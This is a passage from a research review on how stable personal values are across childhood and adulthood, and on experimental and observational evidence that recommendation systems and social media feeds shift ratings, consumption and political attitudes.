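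### Adults whose values kept changing

Many theorists have held that values settle for life in early adulthood. Smallenbroek and colleagues tested this with data covering a much longer period than most earlier studies did. They used a representative sample of 7,833 West Germans born in the late 1960s and the 1970s, who answered questions about their life goals in up to seven surveys between 1990 and 2016. Fewer than a quarter provided data across the full period.

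Over the 26 years, the average rating of openness to change fell by 0.43 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Self-enhancement also fell, while conservation and self-transcendence rose. The averages changed little in people's early twenties. Most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, when values should already have settled.

However, this survey measured values rather crudely. The score for conservation came from two items, on having a happy partnership and having children. A thirty-year-old could easily come to care more about both for reasons that have little to do with a general wish for safety and stability. The score for openness to change came from items on seeing the world and fulfilling one's potential, and a parent of small children may give up on travel without caring any less about novelty.

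Results from the second German group reduce some of this doubt. The group was 242 people with links to the peace movement, most of them highly educated, and their questionnaire was closer to Schwartz's. It defined conservation as social order, politeness and respect for tradition. Conservation still rose between the late twenties and the mid-forties, from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Openness to change dipped during their thirties and then returned to its starting level. Peace activists who volunteer for a survey for decades are unusual, but it is hard to see why that would make them value tradition more.

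The members of each German group were close in age, so they reached each stage of life in roughly the same calendar years. The general sample went through its most changeable decade between 1995 and 2008, so these data cannot separate the effects of getting older from those of living in Germany at that time. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's Dutch study separates the two better because it covered 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over 11 years and took account of unemployment and economic growth. In this study, people's values kept changing into late adulthood, but changed more in the younger age groups. The study also included people who had missed some surveys, whereas Leijen and colleagues used only the 1,599 who answered every time, who may differ from everyone else.

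It is clearer that adults' values change than which way they change. New Zealanders became slightly less attached to conservation values over three years, while both German groups became more attached to them. The changes can also be very slow. At the rate Thalmayer and colleagues measured, a person's score on pure self-interest would take about 52 years to fall by one standard deviation.

A stable overall score for a value may hide changes in its parts. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a survey of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75, led by the psychologist Andrés Gvirtz. Within conformity, older people cared more than younger ones about respect and less about behaving properly, and the two differences largely cancelled out in the overall score. The survey compared people of different ages at one time, so these differences may reflect generation rather than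 age.

### Stability without resistance

If a person's values stay the same for ten years, they may have withstood strong pressure to change or faced none. A correlation between people's answers at different times cannot distinguish these cases. The correlation also falls when people answer carelessly or misunderstand the questions, which children probably do more often.

The effect of such noise is easy to calculate if a questionnaire is equally reliable on both occasions:

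observed correlation = true stability × reliability

A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Suppose a value's true stability is .80 for both children and adults. If the adults' questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and the children's has a reliability of .50, researchers will observe correlations of .64 for adults and .40 for children. They may then conclude that children's values change much more, even though both groups' values change equally.

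Two studies suggest that measurement problems may account for some of the apparent age differences in stability. Daniel and colleagues found that the ten values became easier to tell apart in children's answers as the children grew older, which would make later scores more dependable. Among the Americans, the stability of financial ambitions appeared to vary with age, but the difference vanished when Thalmayer and colleagues dropped the questions that people of different ages seemed to interpret differently.

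Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The high-school students' scores for choosing their own actions had a stability of .30. If the true stability were .90, noise alone could produce that result only if the scores' reliability were about one-third, meaning that about two-thirds of the differences between students' scores were noise. That seems a lot, even for a narrow value. In a study that Döring and colleagues cite, adults' answers over two months correlate at .75 to .87, only a little above the .69 and .77 for people in their twenties over four years. So the young adults' real priorities can't have changed very much, whereas the teenagers' probably did change.

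Adults' values may also be more stable because their lives are more stable. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) followed people in four longitudinal studies that differed in country, setting and the time between surveys. The more life-changing events people had gone through, the more their values changed. Once the researchers accounted for these events, age was only a marginal predictor of value change. If this holds generally, the values of a 40-year-old who loses a job, moves abroad and marries within two years could change about as much as those of a much younger person who went through the same events.

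A review of 25 adult samples, *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, found moderate to high rank-order stability in values, even among people going through potentially life-changing transitions. This stability may partly reflect everyone in a sample going through the same transition, which can shift their values together without changing their order. But the changes in average values were also small, so even a major transition does not seem to change adults' values very much.

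*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes the most drastic change of surroundings in this research, a simulated space mission in which four people spent 180 days sealed inside a building. Power and universalism became less important to them, and benevolence became more important. That makes sense for a tiny group who depended on each other, but no comparison group outside took the same surveys.

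### Why children's values might be easier to change

One explanation is that young children do not yet have values in the full sense. Döring and colleagues note that small children have goals and describe themselves in concrete terms, such as being able to run fast or to add and subtract. During middle childhood they learn to generalise. A girl who likes winning races and getting sums right may come to see that she cares about success, and can then apply that value to new situations. Before that, outside influences can change little except particular likes and goals.

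However, children seem to organise their values much as adults do from an early age. When Döring and colleagues were writing, researchers had found Schwartz's structure in children of seven, the youngest they had studied. Döring and colleagues quote a girl of six and a half who already ranks her values, telling her father that having fun comes first, then love. Her values still have to become more abstract, and she has yet to apply them as widely as an adult would. This may well explain why children's priorities are unsettled at seven, but it is a weaker explanation for the low correlations at 15 to 18, because by then young people have been thinking in general terms for years.

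Another explanation is that values are connected. According to Bardi and colleagues, someone who begins to value conformity more without valuing self-direction less will face repeated conflict. Whenever her manager asks for something she objects to, she will want both to comply and to refuse. Over time she has to resolve the conflict by valuing one or the other less. Any new influence therefore has to shift several priorities at once, and every choice based on the old priorities works against it.

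Connections between values could plausibly make them resist change, but this cannot explain why adults' values resist change more than children's unless the connections are stronger in adults. Bardi and colleagues found that opposing values move in opposite directions in adolescents, and Daniel and colleagues found the same in middle childhood, so children's values change even though they are already linked.

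The link between values and identity is a more plausible explanation, because identity develops mainly during adolescence. Russo and colleagues describe values as close to a person's ideal self, and people are usually content with their values and see no reason to change them. Values may also organise memory, so that people vividly remember events that fit their values and reinterpret those that don't. For example, if Owen thinks of himself as thrifty, he might remember the time his holiday savings paid for a new boiler, but put a wonderful, extravagant weekend down to luck. His young niece has no such self-image to protect. This account fits the ages at which values become more stable, but the studies described here did not test whether people with stronger identities resisted change more.

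Adults have also had more experiences than children. Suppose, artificially, that the importance a person gives to security, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average of the lessons she has drawn from all her relevant experiences. If all her earlier experiences pointed to 0 and ten new ones point to 1, the average rises to 0.20 if she had 40 earlier experiences, but only to 0.02 if she had 400. The shrinking step size in Dean and Morgenstern's model of preferences works similarly.

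If experience were the main cause, though, stability should keep rising through the thirties, forties and fifties, and on most of Thalmayer and colleagues' scales it does not. People may also use their experience less than this account assumes. Russo and colleagues review the hypothesis that values are "truisms", beliefs that people absorb while growing up and rarely have to defend. When the psychologists Maio and Olson asked people to list reasons why values such as helping others were or were not important to them, the importance they gave to those values changed. If people had already worked out their reasons well, listing them should have made little difference.

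Preparing arguments for a value does seem to help people resist attacks on it. In experiments by Bernard and colleagues, people who thought through arguments about equality and then read an attack on it rated equality 0.57 standard deviations more important than a control group did. So resistance may depend less on age than on whether people have ever had to argue for what they believe. Adults will have had more chances to do that than children, though some will never have done it.

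### Who chooses the surroundings

Adults have more say than children over where they spend their time. Someone who values security can take a job in the civil service, marry a cautious person and read a newspaper that focuses on crime. Each choice then tends to confirm that value. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite a study that surveyed police trainees in England before their training and nine months after it. The study suggested that people who already consider certain values important are more likely to develop them further. People who hold opposing values are less affected by the same environment.

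Children's surroundings are largely chosen by other people. Parents influence their children's values by how they raise them and by choosing their schools and other social settings, as Döring and colleagues note. Parents and adolescents tend to have similar values, but parental influence may not explain all of this similarity, because children also influence their parents, and research on families suggests that the tendency to hold certain values is partly genetic. As children become more independent of their family, their values increasingly reflect their own goals. If peers then take over part of the parents' role, a teenager's surroundings may change every time she changes friends.

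This explanation and the one based on stable lives both imply that some of an adult's apparent resistance comes from the adult's circumstances, and would disappear if something else began to select those circumstances. Circumstances probably account for part of the difference between ages, since children change schools, friends and abilities within a few years, but no study described here has measured how large that part is.

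### The impressionable years

The impressionable-years hypothesis, which combines several of these ideas, holds that people form their values up to early adulthood and then largely keep them. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's version, which refers to "formative years," implies that a society's values change mainly because older generations die and younger ones, who grew up in different conditions, replace them.

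Its rivals allow for change throughout life. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) contrast an "age stability" hypothesis with a "situational influence" hypothesis, under which adults' values continue to respond to new events and experiences. Smallenbroek and Stanciu use a broader theory, the neo-socioanalytic model of personality, which has four well-documented principles:

- Rank-order stability increases with age until about 60, then levels off or falls.
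- People mature in the sense of becoming better able to function in society and contribute to it.
- The environment can change people at any age.
- Taking on social roles, such as worker or parent, drives much of the change.

On this view, a man of thirty changes because of his new responsibilities, and he would have changed less if he had still been a student.

The German results fit this model better than the formative-years view. Average values changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, when many people start careers and families. People with a degree began to lose interest in status and success some years later than people without one, perhaps because they entered those roles later. Extending the formative period to the age of 35 or 40 could reconcile the formative-years view with these results, but that view would then not be so different from the idea that values change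 slowly throughout life.

The evidence on generational differences is mixed. The two main Dutch analyses used the same long-running survey. Leijen and colleagues found that each younger generation gave less importance to universalism than the one before it, which fits Inglehart's view. Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied more people with a more flexible method and found few differences between generations but plenty of change within individuals.

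Most of these studies track how values change in ordinary life, so they provide only indirect evidence of how open people are to influence. A direct test would expose people of different ages to the same event or message and compare how much their values change and how long the change lasts. If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, the youngest people's values should change the most, and those changes should last.

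### Events and experiments that have moved adults' values

Some life events do change adults' values. Döring and colleagues report that openness to change becomes more important to people who emigrate to an individualistic country. A study of new parents by the psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues found that mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation. Döring and colleagues suggest that a new life repeatedly makes people behave in ways that conflict with their old values, and they adjust their values to match. Having a child could change Owen's values more than five years of well-chosen menus.

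A large event can change people's values temporarily. Bardi and colleagues describe a study that compared groups of people surveyed before and after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Security was more important to those surveyed after the attacks, but its importance later returned to its earlier level, apparently because people no longer needed to adapt.

Psychologists have also tried to change values deliberately. Milton Rokeach, whose work preceded Schwartz's, confronted people with inconsistencies in how they ranked their values. He told people who ranked freedom high and equality low that they cared about freedom for themselves but not for others. In a related experiment, Hollen used a persuasive message to change how important people considered "a world of beauty", and the change was slightly larger a month later. Hollen also cites research by Rokeach in which changes in values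 lasted a year or more.

Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Rokeach then took their research to television with *The Great American Values Test*, a half-hour film made for research (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2024). Ordinary programmes may have less effect than films designed to challenge people. In *An experimental test of the cultivation of environmental attitudes and values*, Hanson showed 157 people at an American university television with either a lot of environmental content or very little, and found no relationship between what they watched and their attitudes to the environment.

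Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 newer experiments that used Schwartz's theory. The table gives some of the effects as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations.

| What participants did | Change in values | Cohen's d | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and wrote about helping others for 30 minutes | Self-transcendence rose | 0.53 | Straight afterwards |
| The same task, in another experiment | Self-transcendence rose | 0.43 | Four weeks later |
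| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Universalism rose | 0.40 | Straight afterwards |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Conservation fell | 0.53 | Straight afterwards |
| Bicultural people saw pictures of Western culture | Self-enhancement and openness rose | 0.40 | Straight afterwards |
| Bicultural people saw pictures of Chinese culture | Self-transcendence and conservation rose | 0.43 | Straight afterwards |

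These effects are surprisingly large for such short tasks. A change of half a standard deviation in half an hour is more than self-interest would fall in 20 years at the rate Thalmayer and colleagues measured. Either values are much easier to change than decades of surveys suggest, or most of these experiments measured something other than values.

There are good reasons to suspect the second. Russo and colleagues distinguish between making a value more important and making it easier to bring to mind. A person who has just looked at pictures of family meals will have family in mind when she fills in the questionnaire, and may rate it higher than she would have the day before or after. Only two of the 25 experiments measured values again after a delay, one at four weeks and the other at three months. Someone who has spent half an hour writing an essay praising kindness may also feel it would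 look odd to rate kindness as unimportant.

The four-week result is therefore the most informative one in the table. A passing thought cannot explain a change measured after four weeks, although that is still short compared with the years over which value drift builds up. The result also comes from a demanding task, in which participants read evidence about the benefits of focusing on others, ticked off kind things they had done, recalled an occasion when they had helped someone, and tried to persuade a panel of reviewers that kindness matters. The direction of the change also helped, because most people already rank self-transcendence highly and approve of it. Fourteen of the 25 experiments tried only to increase self-transcendence, and a task designed to make people care more about power might meet more resistance.

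The experiments provide little evidence about age, because nearly all the participants were adults, mostly students. Only the film experiment involved adolescents, and its effects, 0.40 and 0.53, are about the same size as those in the adult studies. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but these results don't suggest that teenagers' values move much further than adults' when someone sets out to change them. Teenagers' values were less stable over three years, possibly because more happens in their lives.

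### Feeds as part of a person's surroundings

If adults' values are stable partly because adults choose what surrounds them, a recommender can interfere with that stability by choosing for them. The woman with the video app used to pick her own magazines and cookery programmes. Now the app picks several dozen clips a day. If its choices suit her existing values, it helps keep them stable, as a well-chosen group of friends would. If its choices go against her values, as the most amplified posts on X slightly did, it puts steady pressure on them that she didn't choose and might not notice.

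Feeds also have the features that psychologists associate with lasting change. Russo and colleagues conclude that a single event can change values for good, but that the change is more likely when events are gradual and repeated. Half an hour a day for six months gives the viewer about 180 sessions, each as long as the experimental task on helping others. They also describe five ways in which values change, and a feed could bring about any of them:

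- Its images and music can keep bringing a value to mind.
- The viewer may come to identify with a trainer she admires.
- She may adapt to a community of people who comment on the same videos.
- Some clips argue openly for a way of life.
- Once she is exercising every morning, she may adjust her values to stay consistent with what she does.

But it would be wrong to multiply the experimental effect by 180, because those participants wrote, remembered and argued, while she is mostly watching. Hanson found that people can watch a message without any measurable effect, but tested only a single exposure, not months of them.

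A feed may matter most around major life events. Suppose the viewer moves to another country. Her old routines are gone, and her values are probably more open to change than at any time since her twenties. The app will detect her new searches and viewing hours within days. It might fill her feed with people from her new city, which could speed up her adjustment, or with videos from home in her own language, which could slow it down, much as an outdated model of Owen slowed his. The app could have either effect without becoming more persuasive.

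Children can start using a feed while their values are still forming. Owen's niece is nine. Her parents chose her school and have met most of her friends, but they didn't choose the clips she watches on a tablet, and she didn't fully choose them either. If behaviour shapes later values, as the study of Italian sixth-graders suggests, a feed that changes how children spend their afternoons could affect their values even if no video mentions values.

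Such an effect might not last, because values that are easy to change may also be easy to change back. If 60% of a change survived each year, only about 8% of it would be left after five years, whereas if 90% survived, 59% would be left. So a feed might change a nine-year-old's values more than an adult's and still have less effect on them ten years later. The impressionable-years hypothesis predicts the opposite, that what people take in as children and young adults stays with them. The evidence on stability doesn't settle which is right, because it shows how much children's values change but not how long any one influence lasts.

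The studies of children's values described above were designed to chart development, not to test the effects of feeds. To test those effects, researchers would need to randomly assign children and adults to differently ranked feeds for several months. They would measure participants' values twice within a few weeks at the start, to see how much each age group's answers vary by chance, and again a year or more after the feeds had returned to normal. They would also need to record other changes in participants' lives, since a new school or job could easily have a larger effect than the feed.

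## Evidence that recommendations change tastes and judgements of quality

To test whether recommendations change people's tastes, researchers can vary the recommendations at random and measure what people like afterwards. Experiments outside politics have varied predicted ratings, download counts, film rankings and whole recommendation algorithms, but most did not measure lasting taste.

Suppose the video app marks a workout as a "96% match" for the viewer. The label may raise her rating from three stars to four. If the app also puts more workouts in her feed, she will probably watch more of them, and this change in consumption could happen even if she liked workouts only as much as before. A lasting change in liking would mean that she still chose workouts more often after the recommendations stopped, for example from an unsorted list on another site. If her values had changed, self-discipline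 would also matter more to her in the rest of her life.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

The University of Minnesota runs MovieLens, a website that predicts how many stars each user would give a film. Cosley and colleagues used it for the experiments in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). In one, users re-rated films. Their new ratings were fairly consistent with their old ones when the site showed no prediction, but when it showed a prediction that differed from the old rating, users tended to move towards it. Some changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. In another, users rated films for the first time, and their ratings leaned towards the prediction whether or not the researchers had altered it. Users were also less satisfied with the site when its predictions were inaccurate.

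Some of these users were rating films from memory. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) avoided this by having people watch something new in a laboratory. In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it out of five. The researchers first showed most of them a made-up rating, presented as a recommender system's prediction of the rating they would give.

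| Supposed prediction | When people saw it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5 | After watching | 3.43 |
| None | – | 3.22 |
| 1.5 | After watching | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | Before watching | 2.78 |
| 4.5, from a system still in early development | Before watching | 3.08 |
| 1.5, from a system still in early development | Before watching | 2.83 |

People who saw 4.5 before watching rated the episode 0.70 stars (0.71 standard deviations) higher than those who saw 1.5. The effect was about as strong when people saw the number only after watching. By then it could no longer affect their enjoyment of the episode, so it probably affected how they turned their experience into a rating. When people believed the system was still in early development, the difference was small and not significant, which suggests that they were treating the number as information and not just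 copying it.

In a second experiment, 197 people watched shows chosen by a real recommender, and the researchers raised or lowered some of the predicted ratings they saw by 1.5 stars. Raised predictions led to ratings about half a star higher than lowered ones did, after adjusting for the system's original prediction. Showing accurate predictions made no detectable difference to ratings compared with showing none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star that the researchers added to a prediction raised the rating by 0.35 stars on average.

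This effect can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system predicts four stars for a film that a user would otherwise give three. At the rate found for jokes, the user gives it 3.35, and the system's error appears to be 0.65 stars instead of 1. The system is then trained on a rating that its prediction has influenced.

Recommendations may influence more than ratings. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research in which online recommendations also affected people's economic behaviour. But the laboratory experiments with shows and jokes measured ratings given on the spot. They did not test whether people's liking for the comedy had changed a month later, when they had probably forgotten the number they were shown.

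### A market for unknown songs

Recommenders also show people what is popular. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the effect of this information on 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the band and song names, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

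The researchers divided the people who saw download counts among eight separate "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and people saw only their own world's counts, so the same market could develop eight times. In one version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In another, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for people who saw the counts.

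*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the numerical results. The table uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. It also shows how much a song's share of downloads differed, on average, between separate groups of participants.

| Layout | Download counts | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share |
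|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Hidden | 0.25 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Grid | Visible | 0.35 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Column | Hidden | 0.20 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Column | Visible, with popular songs first | 0.51 | 1.3 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs would be popular. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

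Krumme and colleagues argue that popular songs got more downloads because more people listened to them, not because their popularity made people like them more. They separate the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it afterwards. In their model, the download count and the song's position on the screen affect only the decision to listen. Suppose 40% of the people who hear a song download it. If popularity raises the number of listeners from 50 to 150, downloads triple from 20 to 60, even though listeners like the song no more than before.

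In simulations of the column layout, this model produced a Gini coefficient of 0.52, very close to the real 0.51. The match was less close for the grid, at 0.40 compared with 0.35. Krumme and colleagues had adjusted the strength of social influence in the model to match the data. The fit shows that the results can be explained without changes in liking, but it doesn't rule out such changes.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the popularity ranking of songs in a similar market with 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular became so over time.

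The results were different in a real film-rental service. *Culling the Herd* describes a 24-week experiment, begun in 2012, that manipulated the number of "likes" displayed for films. The 22,043 users who took part paid between $1.30 and $5.20 per rental. Moving a film up one rank raised its weekly sales by 4% on average, but there was little evidence that starting a film at a false rank affected its sales in the long run. People may rely less on popularity when they are paying, or when they already know something about the films.

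### How hard it is to leave a category

Observational studies can follow people for much longer than these experiments. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) cites a 2014 study of MovieLens which found that users who followed recommendations saw slightly more diverse films than users who didn't. The study left out people who followed recommendations only sometimes. Users also chose whether to follow the recommendations, so those who did may have had broader tastes to begin with.

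Rakova and Chowdhury propose a different measure, called "barrier to exit". It is meant to approximate how much effort a user has to make before a system recognises that her preferences have changed. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each book a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a category, such as thrillers. Rystrøm based these scores on how often Amazon's category labels appeared together.
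2. For each period, multiply the user's rating of each book by its fit with the category, and add up the results. If she gives five stars to a thriller with a fit of 1 and four stars to a spy's biography with a fit of 0.5, her "revealed preference" for thrillers is 5 + 2 = 7.
3. Calculate an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below her average over recent periods.
4. Find each time that her revealed preference goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The barrier to exit is the sum of the values in between.

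For example, suppose the thresholds for two readers stay at 8 and 4. (In the real calculation they move over time.)

| Period | Reader A's revealed preference | Reader B's revealed preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (above) | 9 (above) |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 (below) |
| 4 | 5 | |
| 5 | 3 (below) | |
| Barrier to exit | 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 | 6 |

Reader A has the higher barrier because she kept rating thrillers for longer before her score fell below the threshold. People who rate more books tend to have higher barriers for that reason alone, so Rystrøm's analysis accounted for how active each user was. The average barrier grew by 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over twenty years.

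This result does not show that Amazon's recommendations made it harder for people to change their tastes, because the data contain ratings but no record of what Amazon recommended, and no comparison group that shopped without recommendations. A reader whose interest in thrillers fades slowly will have a high barrier whatever the system recommends. Rystrøm's final analysis also had fewer than two measurements per user on average (84,806 from 51,208 users), so the trend comes largely from comparing different people in different years. Amazon grew enormously over the period, and its later customers may have differed from its earlier ones.

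The formula is also an imperfect measure of taste. Even a one-star rating adds to a person's revealed preference, so someone who hated five thrillers gets the same score as someone who loved one. The barrier exists only for people who leave a category, so a reader whom recommendations kept on thrillers for twenty years would not be in the results.

Rystrøm acknowledges that ratings only indirectly measure how people interact with Amazon, and that the analysis covers only very active users, about 50,000 out of 15 million. The study is therefore not conclusive evidence of manipulation.

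### Experiments on working platforms

Platforms can run experiments that outsiders analysing old ratings cannot. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all worked at Netflix, reports an experiment involving 8.56 million subscribers. From February to April 2025, a control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while a treatment group received every improvement that Netflix released over 60 days.

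Viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

These effects on consumption are clear, but effects on liking are harder to see. Subscribers gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings, but these made up a slightly smaller share of what they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommender led people to try a few extra titles that suited them less well. They assume in their model that a recommendation makes a person more likely to choose a title but does not change how much she would enjoy it. The experiment does not test that assumption, because it did not measure what the two groups liked once both had the same recommender.

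Plays across a whole platform can also become more varied while each person's viewing narrows. This would happen if 100 people who all watched the same five hits each switched to a different pair of titles. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations increased engagement and spread total listening more widely. At Netflix, at least, the increase in distinct titles suggests that individual viewing did not narrow.

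Changes in taste may also take longer to appear than most platform experiments last. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) tested ways to promote new and less familiar music on YouTube Music's home page, mostly for two weeks each. It reports gains for new releases but describes two weeks as short compared with the time a listener's repertoire might take to grow.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed people after an intervention had ended. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen treatment group. The boost stopped for each person once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

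The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use was still higher weeks later. These increases are surprisingly large given that only 18% of the treatment group received a sleep reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

Luo and colleagues think the clips gave the recommender new data about users' interests. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little evidence of their interest. When those people responded to a sleep reminder, it started showing them more celebrity content, and they spent more time on the app.

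If this explanation is right, the recommender changed but people's tastes did not. But the clips, or the celebrity videos that followed, could also have made people like celebrities more. To tell these explanations apart, the platform could have shown both groups the same feed after the campaign, ignoring what it had learned from the clips, and compared what they chose to watch. Instead, each person's feed kept adapting to their behaviour.

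### What the studies measured

The table separates the four outcomes. "Changed" means the study found an effect, and a dash means the study did not report a measure of that outcome.

| Study | Rating | Consumption | Liking after recommendations stop | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is seeing believing?* | Changed | – | – | – |
| Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) | Changed | – | – | – |
| Salganik and colleagues | – | Changed | – | – |
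| *Leading the Herd astray* | – | Changed | – | – |
| *Culling the Herd* | – | Changed, with little long-run effect | – | – |
| Rystrøm | Trend over time, cause unknown | – | – | – |
| Aridor and colleagues | Slightly smaller share of thumbs-up | Changed | – | – |
| *Breaking the Loop* | – | Changed | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues | – | Changed, including after the boost | Not separated from continuing recommendations | – |

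None of these nine studies shows that people's tastes stayed different after the recommendations stopped, and none measures a change in values. Such changes may still happen. Laboratory experiments on mere exposure suggest that some of the extra viewing could make people like what they view, at least for a while. A platform could test whether the effect lasts by switching off its recommendations, but it has little commercial reason to do so, and it can no longer observe people once they leave.

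One study connects recommendations outside politics with values. Doting (2026), in *On the Same Page?*, used a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to Schwartz's values. Doting applied it to users' reviews on the book site Goodreads to estimate what each user valued, and to book descriptions to estimate which values the recommended books expressed. Standard recommenders' lists matched users' values weakly but positively, whereas the values that X's algorithm amplified were slightly opposed to those of its users.

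Doting ran the recommenders on past data, so no reader received these recommendations and the study could not detect any effect on readers' values. The estimates of those values may also partly reflect the books being reviewed. Someone who reviews a novel about a power struggle will probably write about power, even if she cares little about having power herself.

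## Evidence that social media feeds change political attitudes

Several research teams have tested whether feeds on real social media platforms change users' political attitudes. A view of a politician or a policy reveals more about a person than a rating of a comedy does, but it is not a value. The best-known results seem to conflict. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes, whereas a 2023 experiment on X found that the platform's algorithm moved some opinions to the right.

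### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between the chronological "Following" feed and the algorithmic "For You" feed, which hid some posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month and paid them to use one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the final survey.

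Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 used the chronological one. Within each group, Gauthier and colleagues compared those who switched to the other feed with those who stayed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points* | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points* | −1.0 points |
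| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points* | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points* | +0.2 points |
| Overall index of attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 standard deviations* | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 standard deviations | 0.00 standard deviations |

*Statistically significant. Points are percentage points, and positive numbers on the overall index are more conservative.

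Republican priorities here include inflation, immigration and crime. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations.

The algorithm changed people's minds about which problems the government should tackle first and about events in the news. It did not change which party they identified with or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Most of the change in views seems to have occurred among Republicans and Independents, with very little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

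### Why switching it off changed nothing

People who switched the algorithm off did not move back to the left. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the shift that came from switching it on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists also appeared more often in the algorithmic feed, while news organisations accounted for 11.3% of its posts, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on started following some of the conservative activists it showed them.

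Those new accounts then changed the chronological feed as well. At the end of the study, conservative accounts would have supplied about 24% of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, compared with about 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Only 599 participants supplied data on their feeds at that stage. If someone follows thirty activists he found through the algorithm and then switches to the chronological feed, he stops seeing posts from accounts he doesn't follow but still sees posts from all thirty activists.

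The participants' answers are consistent with an effect that builds up within weeks and then levels off. Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33.4% lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 40.9% of those who had switched to the algorithmic feed seven weeks earlier and 41.0% of those who had used it all along. The results for policy priorities and the Trump investigations were similar. Other differences between the people who had chosen each feed might also explain this pattern.

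In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether following different accounts changes people's political attitudes, in an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. From August to December 2024, they encouraged some participants to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and paid some of them $20 each time they correctly answered a fortnightly quiz about the creators' videos. Shortly before the US election, the policy views of these paid followers were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people paid to follow non-political creators.

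Part of that gap arose because the people following non-political creators became more conservative. The quizzes had led participants to spend about 10% more time on social media, where right-leaning posts were popular at the time. This counts somewhat against the view that only the choice of accounts matters, but it supports the broader claim that what people see in their feeds can change their opinions.

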